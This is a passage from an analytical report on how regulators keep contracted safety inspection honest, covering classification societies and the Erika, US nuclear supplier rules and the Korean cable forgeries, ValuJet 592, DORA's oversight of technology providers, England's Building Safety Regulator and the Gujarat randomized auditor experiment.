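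These rules protect a repair order once it is on file, but an owner can put pressure on a society before the order is written. A surveyor who expects the owner to switch societies after an expensive finding might describe the frame as worn but acceptable. The old society would then have no repair order to pass on to the new one. The surveyor would be acting like Tirole's supervisor, who sees a fault but doesn't report it.

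### The Erika and the owner's freedom to choose

Critics of classification argue that shipowners can choose both the flag state and the classification society, and can therefore look for the least demanding combination. Flag states earn fees from the ships they register, and societies from the ships they class, so both may lose income if they are stricter than their rivals.

The best-known case is the Erika, a Maltese-flagged tanker built in 1975. On 12 December 1999 it broke in two off Brittany, and roughly 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil polluted the French coast. The Italian society RINA had classed the ship since 1998, when it took over from Bureau Veritas. French courts convicted RINA, the owner, the manager and the oil company Total over the pollution, and France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012.

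The Erika shows that a ship with valid certificates from a leading society could be dangerously weak. It is less useful as evidence that the owner changed societies to find a more lenient one, because the change alone doesn't establish why the owner made it. Both societies belonged to IACS, so the owner had not moved to an obscure certifier. If RINA's surveys were too lenient, the problem was in the mainstream of the industry.

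The EU tightened its rules on societies after the disaster, then replaced them with the 2009 regulation and a companion directive. The European Commission now decides which societies EU flag states may use. According to EUR-Lex's official summary, *EU sea safety*, the aim is to make each society apply the same standards to every ship in its register, whatever its flag. The Commission assesses each society at least every two years and can inspect ships at random. It can fine a society up to 5 percent of its average annual turnover from the work the regulation covers. A society that tries to insure itself against the fine loses its recognition.

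These reforms reduce the owner's choice among European flags, but an owner can still register a ship elsewhere. Countries outside the EU can authorise societies that the EU doesn't recognise, provided those societies meet IMO's code. Much then depends on how carefully each flag state checks the societies it authorises.

Port inspections are a check that the owner doesn't choose. Countries inspect foreign ships in their harbours and can detain dangerous ones. The Paris Memorandum of Understanding, an agreement among European countries and Canada, ranks recognised organisations by the detentions for which inspectors hold them responsible. In its tables from the early 2020s, most IACS members were in the top group, and the lowest-ranked were generally small societies outside IACS. The EU regulation requires the Commission to consider these data when it sets performance criteria for societies.

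The rankings are more informative for large societies than for small ones. Suppose inspectors blame one society for detentions in 1 percent of inspections and another in 3 percent. Over 60 inspections, the better society has about a 55 percent chance of no such detentions (0.99^60), and the worse one has about a 16 percent chance (0.97^60). Over 600 inspections, they would average about 6 and 18 detentions, and the worse society would rarely match the better one's record by chance.

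Even a large difference between societies has more than one possible explanation. A lenient society may let its ships deteriorate, or owners of deteriorating ships may choose it because it is lenient. Port inspectors also spend much less time on a ship than a full class survey takes and seldom see inside a loaded cargo tank, so they could miss a corroded frame that the society also missed.

The societies reply that competition has limits. IACS (2025) puts its members' share at over 90 percent of the world's merchant tonnage, so an owner who wants a society outside the association has relatively few established alternatives. Members must also apply common structural rules to bulk carriers and double-hull oil tankers with building contracts signed since April 2006, so an owner can't get a thinner tanker hull approved by switching members. But for many other technical requirements, a member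 can declare a reservation if it gives technical reasons.

IACS also points to its quality certification scheme, which it has required its members to follow since the early 1990s. RINA was a member when it certified the Erika, so the scheme did not prevent that failure. IACS has since revised the scheme, and IMO's code now requires outside certification of every recognised organisation's quality system. The EU went further and made its recognised societies set up a separate body to assess them, and the Commission reviews that body.

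Common rules and quality audits make it harder for societies to compete by offering weaker written standards. They have less effect on a surveyor's judgement about whether a particular frame is too corroded, because surveyors at two societies may apply the same written rule differently. A second survey by someone the owner neither chooses nor pays would test that judgement more directly. The Commission's random ship inspections can provide this check for some ships, and comparing their findings with the society's latest survey would show how often its surveyors had missed or understated a defect.

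## How do nuclear power and aviation keep contracted work under audit?

A nuclear operator or an airline needs its national regulator's licence to operate and can't choose a different regulator, whereas a shipowner can change classification societies. But much of its safety-critical work is done by other companies, some of which hold no licence. Regulators in both industries make the licence holder responsible for this work and also place some duties on contractors.

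### Quality rules and defect reports at US reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors. Its main quality rules, called Appendix B, date from 1970 and are in the Code of Federal Regulations. The first rule lets a company applying for a licence delegate the work of setting up and running its quality assurance programme to contractors, agents or consultants, but the company "shall retain responsibility" for the programme. An operator could therefore hire an engineering firm to audit a valve maker, but if that firm missed a fault, the NRC could still take action against the operator.

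Appendix B also requires some independence. In the passages that NRC staff quote, auditors must have no direct responsibility for the area they audit, and quality staff must have enough organisational freedom to identify problems. An operator's own employees can meet this standard. Operators also audit suppliers jointly through the Nuclear Procurement Issues Corporation. The NRC visits suppliers itself, though not often. One recent NRC summary lists 13 supplier inspections, three licensing audits and one joint industry audit that NRC staff observed.

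A separate regulation, *10 C.F.R. Part 21—Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance*, puts duties on the suppliers of "basic components". It defines a basic component as one that helps to keep the reactor's coolant contained, shut the reactor down safely, or limit an accident that could expose people outside the plant to radiation.

Under 10 CFR Part 21, a supplier's director or responsible officer who learns of a likely defect in a basic component must notify the NRC. The first notice is due within two days and a written report within 30. The supplier can't leave the reporting to its customer. Purchase orders for basic components must include a flow-down clause stating that Part 21 applies. Firms covered by the regulation must also admit NRC inspectors, whether or not their contracts provide for it.

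The duty to report works best when a supplier discovers an honest mistake. A laboratory director who is forging results, as Bradken's was, will not report herself. Part 21 also leaves out many firms that sell parts to plants, because it binds only those that supply basic components, as the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions about Quality Assurance for New Reactors* explains. In 2016 the NRC dropped a planned revision of Part 21 to save resources, although its staff kept writing guidance.

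In February 2022 the NRC's inspector general published two reports on counterfeit and fraudulent parts. According to Mondaq's *NRC*, a legal analysis, the inspector general found that such parts had been in use on three occasions, that operators did not track them in their systems for correcting faults, and that the NRC had not processed allegations about them for several years. NRC managers replied that they had no evidence that counterfeit parts had endangered a reactor. This lack of evidence offers limited reassurance if neither the operators nor the agency had been tracking such parts.

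### Ordinary parts in safety systems

Suppose a nuclear plant needs a new relay to start an emergency cooling pump. The original supplier has closed, but an electrical firm sells a similar relay to factories. The plant can use that relay after "commercial-grade dedication", a process meant to give reasonable assurance that an ordinary part will perform its safety function.

Engineers identify the relay's critical characteristics, such as switching time, coil voltage and ability to work during an earthquake. They then verify each one by inspection, test or analysis. If tests after delivery are not enough, they can also survey the manufacturer, watch production or study the part's past performance. A relay that passes counts as equivalent to one made under Appendix B.

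The manufacturer, an outside specialist or the plant itself can do this work. The Code of Federal Regulations defines whoever does it as the "dedicating entity", which must evaluate faults, report defects and keep records that others can audit. The electrical firm has no obligation to the NRC, though the Code lets it report a problem voluntarily. If it later learns that a batch of springs was weak, it may not know that any of its relays are in a reactor.

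A part doesn't qualify as commercial grade, and so can't be dedicated, if someone must inspect it during manufacture because later tests can't verify a critical characteristic. This limit matters for castings and welds.

Tests also help only if engineers choose the right characteristics to test. In *A 21st Century Nuclear Industry Needs a 21st Century Quality Approach*, a presentation for the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, Richter (2026) argues that dedication "is failing in practice". He cites a 2025 NRC notice, which he reads as showing repeated cases of unidentified critical characteristics, missing documents and uncontrolled digital devices inside equipment. For example, a relay might contain a chip that nobody had thought to test.

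### The Korean cable scandal

In November 2012, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), which operates South Korea's reactors, admitted that eight suppliers had faked 60 quality certificates for 7,682 components, according to the trade magazine POWER. KHNP shut down two reactors, Yonggwang 5 and 6, to replace the parts. World Nuclear News' *Korea probes forged quality certificates* reports that three other reactors could keep running during the work.

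The cable case followed in May 2013, after an anonymous tip. The cables control valves that cool the fuel or hold back radioactive material in an emergency. SHINE's *S. Korea idles 2 nuke plants after cable tests faked* reports that the cables had failed to meet international standards and that the company hired to test them fabricated the results.

According to WISE International (2017), an anti-nuclear group, the regulator ordered two running reactors to shut down and kept a third shut after maintenance. All three restarted in January 2014. A newly built fourth reactor could not begin operating until it had new cables, and two more under construction were delayed because their cables had failed tests.

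Saehan Total Engineering Provider tested the cables, and Kepco E&C, the group's engineering company, reviewed its certificates. According to The Himalayan Voice (2013), a blog that reposted a press report, Saehan's senior officials and investors included current and former Kepco E&C employees or members of their families. KHNP officials were also accused of ordering Kepco E&C to ignore the faked certificates. These were allegations at the time, but a newspaper summary in Physics Today's *South Korean nuclear scandal growing* (2013) also describes close ties among operators, suppliers and testing companies.

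An affiliate test based on corporate control would have identified the tie between KHNP and Kepco E&C, which belong to the same group. It might have missed Saehan, because a company's employees and their relatives can hold shares in a laboratory that the company doesn't control. A rule for testers therefore needs to cover personal and family interests too, as the EU's rule for classification societies does.

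World Nuclear News' *Indictments for South Korea forgery scandal* reports that investigators later found forgeries in 277 of 22,000 test documents for 20 reactors and in 2,010 of 218,000 for eight more. About 0.9 percent of the documents in the larger set were forged, so an auditor who picked 100 at random and traced each back to the laboratory would have had about a 40 percent chance of finding no forgeries. Bradken's forgeries were far more frequent, so they would have been much easier to catch this way.

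Prosecutors indicted 100 people from KHNP, its suppliers and the certifying firms, according to Nuclear Monitor (2013). Amendments to South Korea's Nuclear Safety Act in 2014 gave the regulator power to inspect suppliers and testing firms, and obliged them to report parts that failed to meet requirements. Personal ties had helped to hide test results, so another law limited the jobs that nuclear companies' staff could take with suppliers after leaving.

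### France's limit on tiers

French rules restrict how many levels of contractors can separate the operator from the work. In *Question écrite n° 60984*, the member of parliament Chassaigne reminded ministers that a parliamentary office had found as many as eight levels in some cases. EDF, which runs the country's power reactors, put a limit into its contracts. Under its *Cahier des charges social* (2012), the contract holder "is authorised only two levels of subcontracting" and must get EDF's acceptance of each subcontractor. A government reply to the Assemblée nationale gives the same limit as three levels because it includes the contract holder.

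EDF allows formal exceptions to its limit on subcontracting tiers for specific or rare skills, such as certification, independent inspection and outside expert assessment. The limit therefore need not prevent an independent inspector from working at the lowest tier.

Article L593-6-1 of the environmental code, as quoted in an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, provides that a decree "may regulate or limit" the use of contractors and subcontractors. A 2016 decree used this power to set a binding limit, also at second-rank subcontractors. Newcleo's *Maîtrise et enjeux de la sous-traitance* (2026), a reactor developer's summary, gives the purpose as preventing the dilution of responsibility. The limit covers work important to safety inside a plant, from the start of operation through dismantling, so a foundry that casts a pump casing at its own works falls outside it, however many tiers down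 the foundry is.

Levels of subcontracting are harder to count when companies belong to the same group. Some members of parliament proposed a limit of one level, and their proposal addressed contracts between a parent company and its subsidiary. If such a contract counts as a level, a group that keeps each trade in a separate company could reach the limit without hiring an outsider. If it doesn't count, the work could pass through several companies in the group before the first level is counted.

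A French ministerial order of February 2012, published in the Journal officiel (2012), also requires the operator itself to supervise contractors who do work important to safety. It may not entrust this supervision to another contractor. In particular cases the operator may take outside help, provided it keeps the skills to remain in control and makes sure its helpers are competent, independent and impartial. An American operator can hire a firm to run its audits of a valve maker, whereas a French operator can bring that firm's engineer along but must keep its own staff in charge.

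### ValuJet flight 592

Licences did not prevent one of the worst American accidents involving contracted maintenance. ValuJet Airlines used SabreTech, an FAA-certified repair station, for heavy maintenance. On 11 May 1996, its flight 592 crashed in the Everglades about ten minutes after leaving Miami for Atlanta, killing all 110 people on board.

The aircraft was carrying oxygen generators, canisters that use a chemical reaction to supply passengers' emergency masks and produce intense heat in the process. SabreTech's workers had not fitted safety caps to them, and a stock clerk labelled them "empty", according to AVweb's *Close-Up*. At least one generator went off and started a fire in a cargo hold that had no smoke detector or fire suppression system.

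The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, named three probable causes, quoted in full in Aerossurance's *ValuJet Flight 592*. SabreTech failed to prepare, package and identify the generators properly. ValuJet failed to oversee its contract maintenance. The FAA failed to require smoke detection and fire suppression in that type of hold, though the board had recommended both in 1988.

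The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported that the initial draft by the board's staff named the shortcomings of the FAA and SabreTech as the probable causes. The board added ValuJet's failure to oversee its contractor, and so treated the airline as a cause of an accident that began with another firm's mistakes.

In its recommendation letter, the NTSB also said the FAA had contributed to the accident by poorly monitoring both ValuJet's oversight of its contractors and SabreTech's repair station certificate. The FAA could therefore have overseen the work through either the airline or the repair station, and did neither well. ValuJet had a policy against carrying hazardous materials but had not made sure that its own staff and SabreTech's knew about it.

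The fatal errors also came after the repair work. SabreTech's staff had taken the generators out of other aircraft, and the danger arose when they packed them for return to ValuJet. An auditor who checked only repairs to aircraft in service could have missed these errors. The NTSB (1997) therefore examined how both companies handled company materials as well as how they did maintenance.

SabreTech later asked a federal court to interpret its contracts with ValuJet, and argued that a service agreement prevented ValuJet from seeking damages for negligence (CNNMoney, 1997). A contract can settle which company bears a loss, but the airline and the repair station each keep their duties to the FAA.

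### Contract maintenance rules today

The current airline rule, section 121.368, covers any "maintenance provider", which eCFR defines as anyone who does maintenance for the airline except a person whom the airline both trains and employs directly. A sister company's mechanics are therefore maintenance providers, so an airline cannot avoid the rule by moving its hangar staff into an affiliate. The definition applies whatever the parties call the arrangement. FAA's current guidance, *AC 120-106B* (2024), notes that the industry has used many other terms, including "vendor" and "on call".

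The airline must be directly in charge of the safety-related work it contracts out, which is a fairly loose standard. But the Code of Federal Regulations also requires the provider to follow the airline's maintenance manual and work under the airline's supervision and control. For example, a repair shop can't simply use its preferred method for fixing a wheel. These duties address the NTSB's finding that ValuJet had relied on its contractor without checking enough of its work.

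Repair stations also contract out work, under section 145.217 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The FAA must approve each maintenance function that a station contracts out, such as plating landing-gear parts, and the station must keep a record of each outside facility's name, functions and any FAA certificate. Unlike the Navy, which approves the supplier of a critical part, the FAA approves the function, so a station could switch plating shops without a new approval. Inspectors would then need the station's records to find the new shop.

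A repair station that uses an uncertified shop must verify the work and have a contract that lets the FAA inspect and observe it. If the shop turns FAA inspectors away, the station may not return the part to service. This gives the FAA access to a firm it doesn't license, and gives the station a strong reason to choose a shop that will cooperate.

### What the inspector general found

The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG) has found problems mainly with how airlines' responsibility for contracted maintenance is enforced. Before its 2005 audit, the DOT OIG explained that when an airline used an uncertified shop, the shop in effect became an extension of the airline's maintenance organisation. The FAA relied on the airline to judge whether the shop had adequate equipment, facilities and staff. The audit found that neither the FAA nor the airlines were overseeing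 the work at these shops, according to a DOT OIG summary.

In testimony to Congress, DOT OIG (2009) reported that the FAA also relied heavily on airlines' audits when approving certified stations for substantial maintenance, even if the airline had known quality assurance problems. The FAA could therefore accept a weak contractor on the judgement of an airline whose oversight it had reason to doubt.

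Recent audits suggest that the FAA still struggles to check the airlines themselves. In February 2026 the inspector general concluded that the agency's staffing, workforce planning and travel budget were insufficient to oversee safety risks at United Airlines, according to Bloomberg Government's *FAA Resources 'Insufficient' to Oversee United Safety Risks* (2026). Newsday reported that front-line managers had told inspectors to work remotely when they couldn't travel, although agency policy was to postpone such inspections. Inspectors on a video call can see only what the person holding the camera shows them.

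At SkyWest, a regional airline, the FAA had addressed 26 of 32 problems that came to light from 2021 onward, but others persisted, including the improper deferral of safety items, according to AVweb's *DOT Watchdog Faults FAA Oversight Of SkyWest Maintenance Practices*. Neither audit was mainly about contractors, but an airline is the first check on its contractors, and an FAA that can't inspect the airline thoroughly will learn little about how well the airline checks them. The FAA also oversees more than 5,000 certified repair stations, according to its own count, published in AIN.

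### Whether responsibility stays or follows the work

In both industries, the licence holder remains responsible for contracted work. Contractors are also responsible, but mainly when they hold a licence themselves or supply something the law classes as safety-related.

| Arrangement | What the licence holder keeps | What the contractor owes the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| A US reactor buys a basic component | Responsibility for the quality programme | Reports of defects, and access for inspectors |
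| A US reactor uses an ordinary part after dedication | The same | Nothing from the maker; the dedicating entity reports defects |
| A French reactor contracts out work important to safety | Supervision, which it may not hand over | The rules on tiers and supervision bind the operator first |
| A US airline uses a certified repair station | Direct charge of covered work | The duties of its own certificate, including reports of serious defects |
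| A US repair station uses an uncertified shop | Direct charge, and a final test or inspection | Access for the FAA, through its contract with the station |

The licence holder remains responsible for contracted work, so it has a reason to choose contractors carefully. Contractors also have their own duties, which give the regulator information that the licence holder may lack or prefer not to pass on. For example, a pump maker that discovers a bad batch has to tell the NRC, even if its customer would rather finish a repair first.

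The electrical firm with the weak springs has no such duty, and neither does an uncertified plating shop. The weakest part of both systems is that if the dedicating entity or repair station doesn't ask the right questions, no one who knows about the fault has to report it.

When firms share responsibility, each may assume that the other has checked. ValuJet and SabreTech each blamed the other after the crash. France's supervision rule reduces this risk by making one company responsible for the checking, but it still depends on the operator having enough qualified people.

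### Cost and lost suppliers

American nuclear operators have long complained that quality rules drive suppliers away. According to the NRC, an industry petitioner argued in the 1990s that Part 21 discouraged firms from maintaining nuclear quality programmes and led some to refuse to supply parts. It wanted a broader definition of commercial-grade items, which it expected to bring more reasonable prices and delivery times without harming safety.

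The NRC largely agreed. Before 1995, a part qualified only if it had no requirements unique to nuclear plants, had other uses and could be ordered from a catalogue. The new definition for power plants covered nearly any part that its maker had not designed and built as a basic component. More firms could then sell parts for reactors without a nuclear quality programme, but the buyer or another dedicating entity had to do more of the testing.

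Part of Richter's 2026 complaint is that strict reliance on Appendix B pushes operators towards dedication, which he considers riskier than letting suppliers build to nuclear requirements under a general quality standard such as ISO 9001. Classification societies' experience with such standards is a reason for caution. But Richter also wants buyers to pass specific nuclear requirements down to suppliers, so he isn't proposing to rely on a quality certificate alone.

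Airlines make a simpler case for contract maintenance, based on cost. One defender of the practice told the Senate Commerce Committee that it lets airlines spend less "while maintaining a high level of safety". The inspector general didn't dispute that it could save airlines money. In response to the inspector general's report, the FAA agreed to identify the stations doing critical repairs and send inspectors where the risk was greatest (DOT OIG, 2003). Like the industry's critics, the repair stations' trade association, ARSA, wanted better-targeted inspections, and years later it publicised another inspector general report that found the FAA too slow in making this change.

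The NRC is now considering a much larger concession. On 1 July 2026 it proposed Appendix T, a voluntary alternative to Appendix B that it expects to support "a more flexible supply chain" (NRC, 2026). The proposal is part of a package that officials said could save the agency and industry up to $1.86 billion, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). That figure covers the whole package, so it doesn't show what the quality rules cost. The NRC's chairman told reporters that the agency hopes to consider a final rule around the end of the year or early in 2027, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

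The NRC may no longer need to oversee suppliers at plants that use Appendix T. In *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards judges that Appendix T would still meet the purpose of Appendix B. The committee suggests reconsidering the ban on using it for first-of-a-kind plants, partly because suppliers might otherwise have to run two quality programmes. It warns, however, that removing detailed requirements across the wider package could introduce new safety weaknesses.

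To use the proposed Appendix T, a plant must repeat an earlier design, have safety equipment unchanged from the first plant's, and have procedures for applying the new rules. As the committee describes them, these conditions do not require the plant to use the same suppliers. A new foundry could therefore cast a pump casing to the earlier design, and the operator might be the only licence holder or regulator to check it.

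## What changes when the state inspects the contractor directly or assigns the inspector?

Contracts and licences leave some suppliers, such as an electrical firm whose relay ends up in a reactor, with no duty to any regulator. A legislature can close this gap by giving inspectors power over the supplier itself, as US and European banking laws do. It can also stop firms from choosing their own inspectors, as England has done for tall residential buildings. The Indian state of Gujarat tested this approach in a large experiment.

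### Work done for American banks

American banks hire outside firms for routine work such as processing payments and keeping accounts. When a bank has such work done "by contract or otherwise", on or off its premises, the Bank Service Company Act lets the bank's regulator regulate and examine the work to the same extent as if the bank were doing it on its own premises (U.S. Code, *Regulation and examination of bank service companies*). An examiner can therefore ask the processing firm how it corrects payment errors, just as they could ask the bank, whatever the contract says about audits.

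The words "or otherwise" can cover work done inside a corporate group. A naval statute with the same wording would cover the stress calculation that the hypothetical shipyard gets from its sister company without a purchase order, but it would not give inspectors access to the office abroad.

Under an earlier version of the law, which appears beside the U.S. Code's *Services to nonstockholders or nonmembers*, a bank could not contract out a service until both it and the provider had given the regulator satisfactory assurances that examiners could inspect the work. The regulator can now inspect without these assurances, but it may learn of the arrangement later. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises federal law, the bank must notify its regulator within 30 days of signing the contract or of the service starting, whichever comes first. A new firm could therefore process payments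 for almost a month before the regulator knew.

The Act covers only the kinds of service it authorises, and it is less clear about lower-tier suppliers. A processing firm's own supplier arguably does work that the bank "causes to be performed", but the bank has the duty to notify and may not know that the supplier exists.

### Audit rights and subcontracting under DORA

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, combines compulsory contract terms with direct supervision. It covers the information and communications technology that banks, insurers and other financial firms buy from outside suppliers.

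According to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*, financial firms' contracts with technology providers must include terms on audit and inspection, cooperation with regulators, subcontracting and termination. If the service supports a "critical or important function", the provider must also take part in tests that imitate real cyberattacks and meet further obligations concerning its subcontractors.

A bank therefore can't give up its audit rights in return for a lower price. But DORA places this duty on the bank, so access further down the chain still depends on flow-down clauses. If the bank's payments company doesn't secure audit rights at the data centre where it rents servers, the bank has no right to enter.

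Financial firms must also keep a register of their technology contracts. Mondaq's *Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* reports that compiling these registers made firms map their dependence on suppliers and renegotiate contracts with missing terms. Malta's financial regulator found in its 2025 checks that some firms had still only partly adopted the required terms and that some arrangements had no formal contract, according to Legal 500's *MFSA Dear CEO Letter* (2026).

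In September 2026 the European Banking Authority extended similar requirements to services other than technology. Its 2019 guidelines covered "outsourcing", meaning work that a firm would otherwise do itself. Legal 500's *Beyond Outsourcing* (2026) explains that the new guidelines cover almost any continuing or recurring service that supports the firm's work, including those from companies in the same group. Firms will gain less by arguing that an arrangement isn't outsourcing. The new guidelines have no application date yet.

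### Direct supervision of critical technology providers

DORA doesn't rely on contracts for the most important technology providers. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities published a list of critical providers on 18 November 2025. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that they began with data from registers kept by the providers' customers, the financial firms. The list has 19 names, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*.

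One of the three authorities becomes each listed provider's Lead Overseer. It can request information, inspect the provider and send it recommendations directly. According to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*, providers that aren't on the list remain outside this EU-level supervision. That limit is reasonable if the main worry is that one failure could disrupt many banks at once. It would suit a shipyard's suppliers less well, because a small foundry that makes one hull fitting a year could still cause the loss of a submarine.

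National borders also limit the overseers' reach. Mondaq's *ESAs And UK Regulators Sign Memorandum Of Understanding On Cross Border Oversight* describes a memorandum between the EU authorities and British regulators that sets conditions for EU inspections in the United Kingdom. The overseer can inspect there only if it can't meet its aims through the provider's EU subsidiaries or other measures in the EU. The provider must consent, and the British regulators, who will typically get three to six weeks' notice, must not object. The provider can therefore refuse an inspection or take time to prepare for it. The memorandum isn't binding, and either side can end it with 30 days' notice.

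Britain has its own system for critical providers, and Mondaq's *Von Outsourcing zu Infrastruktur* reports that new designations appeared on 13 July 2026.

It is too early to tell whether direct supervision prevents failures. Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA* reports 3,383 major incidents in 2025, of which about 29 percent, or roughly 980, began with failures at outside providers. The authorities named the 19 providers when the year was nearly over, so these figures are mainly a baseline. A later rise would be hard to interpret, because closer supervision could lead firms to report incidents they had previously missed.

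### Who inspects a tall building in England

On 14 June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a London apartment block with combustible cladding, killed 72 people. At the time, a developer could have the local council check a tall building or hire a private inspector, much as a shipowner chooses a classification society.

The Building Safety Act 2022 removed this choice for higher-risk buildings. Thomson Snell & Passmore's *Building Safety Act 2022* (2026) defines these as buildings at least 18 metres or seven storeys high with at least two homes. A new public body, the Building Safety Regulator, is now the only building control authority for them.

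The Act also created three approval steps, called gateways. Hope-Collins (2025), the regulator's operational policy lead, says that Gateway 1 concerns planning, Gateway 2 checks the design against the Building Regulations before work begins, and Gateway 3 checks compliance before anyone moves into a new building. Gateways 2 and 3, which Rock (2026) calls "hold points" in *Gateway 2*, are routing rules that apply to the building regardless of who designed or built it, so a developer can't avoid them by passing the work to a subcontractor or a sister company.

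Removing private inspectors would not, on its own, have prevented the Grenfell fire, because a public inspector, the local council's building control department, had signed off the tower's refurbishment. The Act's stricter evidence requirements and its power to stop work may matter more.

Gateways also depend on evidence from companies that the regulator does not supervise. The public inquiry into the fire found that makers of the cladding and insulation had misled customers about their products' safety. England still has no single regulator for construction products, according to Thomson Snell & Passmore. A February 2026 government paper proposed one with the power to demand test information. Without such a regulator, an inspector at Gateway 2 may have to rely on a manufacturer's account of its own fire tests.

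### Delays at the Building Safety Regulator

When a developer can't choose another inspector, a slow one delays the whole project. Inside Housing's *BSR triples its rate of Gateway 2 decisions* reports that the average wait for a Gateway 2 decision had reached 36 weeks by July 2025. A House of Lords committee warned that delays had made tall buildings less viable to build and kept residents in unsafe homes longer.

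The regulator had also inherited 45 projects awaiting Gateway 2 approval when AIS Surveyors, a private approver, collapsed, according to Construction Enquirer's *Safety Regulator misses deadline to clear Gateway 2 backlog*. The regulator had expected to clear them by April 2025, but months later it had approved only 14.

After the government announced reforms in June 2025, the regulator set up a central unit for new buildings, gave applicants account managers, and began sending batches of applications to outside experts. These experts contract with the regulator, so the developer still doesn't choose them. On 27 January 2026 the regulator left the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety agency, and became a separate body.

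The Building Safety Regulator made more than 700 decisions in the last quarter of 2025, compared with just over 200 in the first. Between 1 October 2025 and 25 February 2026, the number of its oldest new-build cases fell from 91 to three. But applications kept arriving, and the number of live new-build cases rose slightly over the same period, from 152 to 155 (Building Safety Regulator, 2026).

Inside Housing's *Building Safety Regulator approves seven in 10 Gateway 3 applications* gives times for May to July 2026. All three are well above the legal limits.

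| Application | Legal limit | Time taken, May to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway 2, new building | 12 weeks | 22 weeks to approve |
| Gateway 2, repairs to an existing building | 8 weeks | More than 30 weeks |
| Gateway 3 | 8 weeks | 16 weeks on average |

The delays to repairs are particularly worrying because people live in the buildings. *Cladding remediation backlog increases 12% as approvals slow* (Loc, 2026) reports that approvals were taking 33 weeks and that 4,697 blocks were being monitored for possible cladding work, 12 percent more than in January. Some of that increase may be due to officials identifying more dangerous buildings. Approvals have been faster for newer applications, averaging 22 weeks for external repairs applied for in the past year, according to the regulator.

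The regulator approved 39 percent of Gateway 2 applications in August 2025 and 91 percent in the three months to July 2026. Developers may be sending better applications, and account managers now help them fix problems that would once have led to rejection. Officials under pressure to work faster may also have become more lenient. The approval rate doesn't show which explanation is right, but a second team could find out by reviewing a random sample of approved designs without knowing the original decision.

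### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on choosing and paying auditors comes from a field experiment on industrial pollution that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with Gujarat's pollution regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, the state's High Court had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor they hired and paid.

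The existing system limited each audit team to 15 plants a year, barred audit firms from serving one plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports. Despite these safeguards, plants, auditors and officials all considered the reports unreliable. *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary from the research centre J-PAL, puts the average fee at about 24,000 rupees and the average cost of a proper audit at 40,000, so many auditors evidently didn't take all the measurements they reported.

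The experiment included all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that were eligible for this kind of audit. The researchers randomly placed 233 in a new system and left 240 in the old one. The experiment ran for the 2009 and 2010 audit years.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant negotiated and paid the fee | A central pool paid a fixed 45,000 rupees |
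| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of the readings, without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

The repeat measurements, or back-checks, used the same methods at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. If the checks at each plant were independent, an auditor who invented readings at ten plants would have had about an 11 percent chance (0.8^10) of avoiding every back-check. The college staff never competed for these audits, because their colleges held a different class of certificate.

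Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked plants in the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, but the back-checks found that 59 percent did. Auditors had reported 73 percent of plants as just under the limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it, while the back-checks found 19 percent in that range.

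Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings in the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system reduced this by about 23 percentage points, or 80 percent. Some false reporting continued. Auditors in the new system placed 39 percent of plants just under the particulate limit, while the back-checks placed 14 percent there.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported violations more often at plants assigned to it than at plants that had hired it. The result therefore isn't explained by better auditors being more willing to join the new system.

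Plants responded to the new system by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the old system accounted for part of the difference, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

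The improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This is probably because the regulator seldom imposed serious penalties for small violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Plants had little reason to improve after a truthful report unless a serious penalty was likely.

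### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment shows that random assignment, central payment and back-checks together made reports more truthful. It can't show how much each contributed, because plants in the new system got all three. A navy that assigned auditors but never repeated their tests could not expect the same result.

The evidence on the payments for accuracy, which began a year later, is weaker. When they began, reported pollution in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with the old system. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so another change at the start of the second year could explain the rise.

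Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, an auditor would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with back-checks. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could invent them and still collect the higher fee, or a plant could pay the auditor secretly, as in Tirole's model of a supervisor and an agent. They also warn that the people who do the back-checks might eventually collude with the auditors, which a two-year study would be unlikely to detect.

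Duflo and colleagues cite similar but less direct evidence from credit ratings. The study they cite compared two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency had more business at stake. This is consistent with payment affecting judgement, but the comparison was not randomized.

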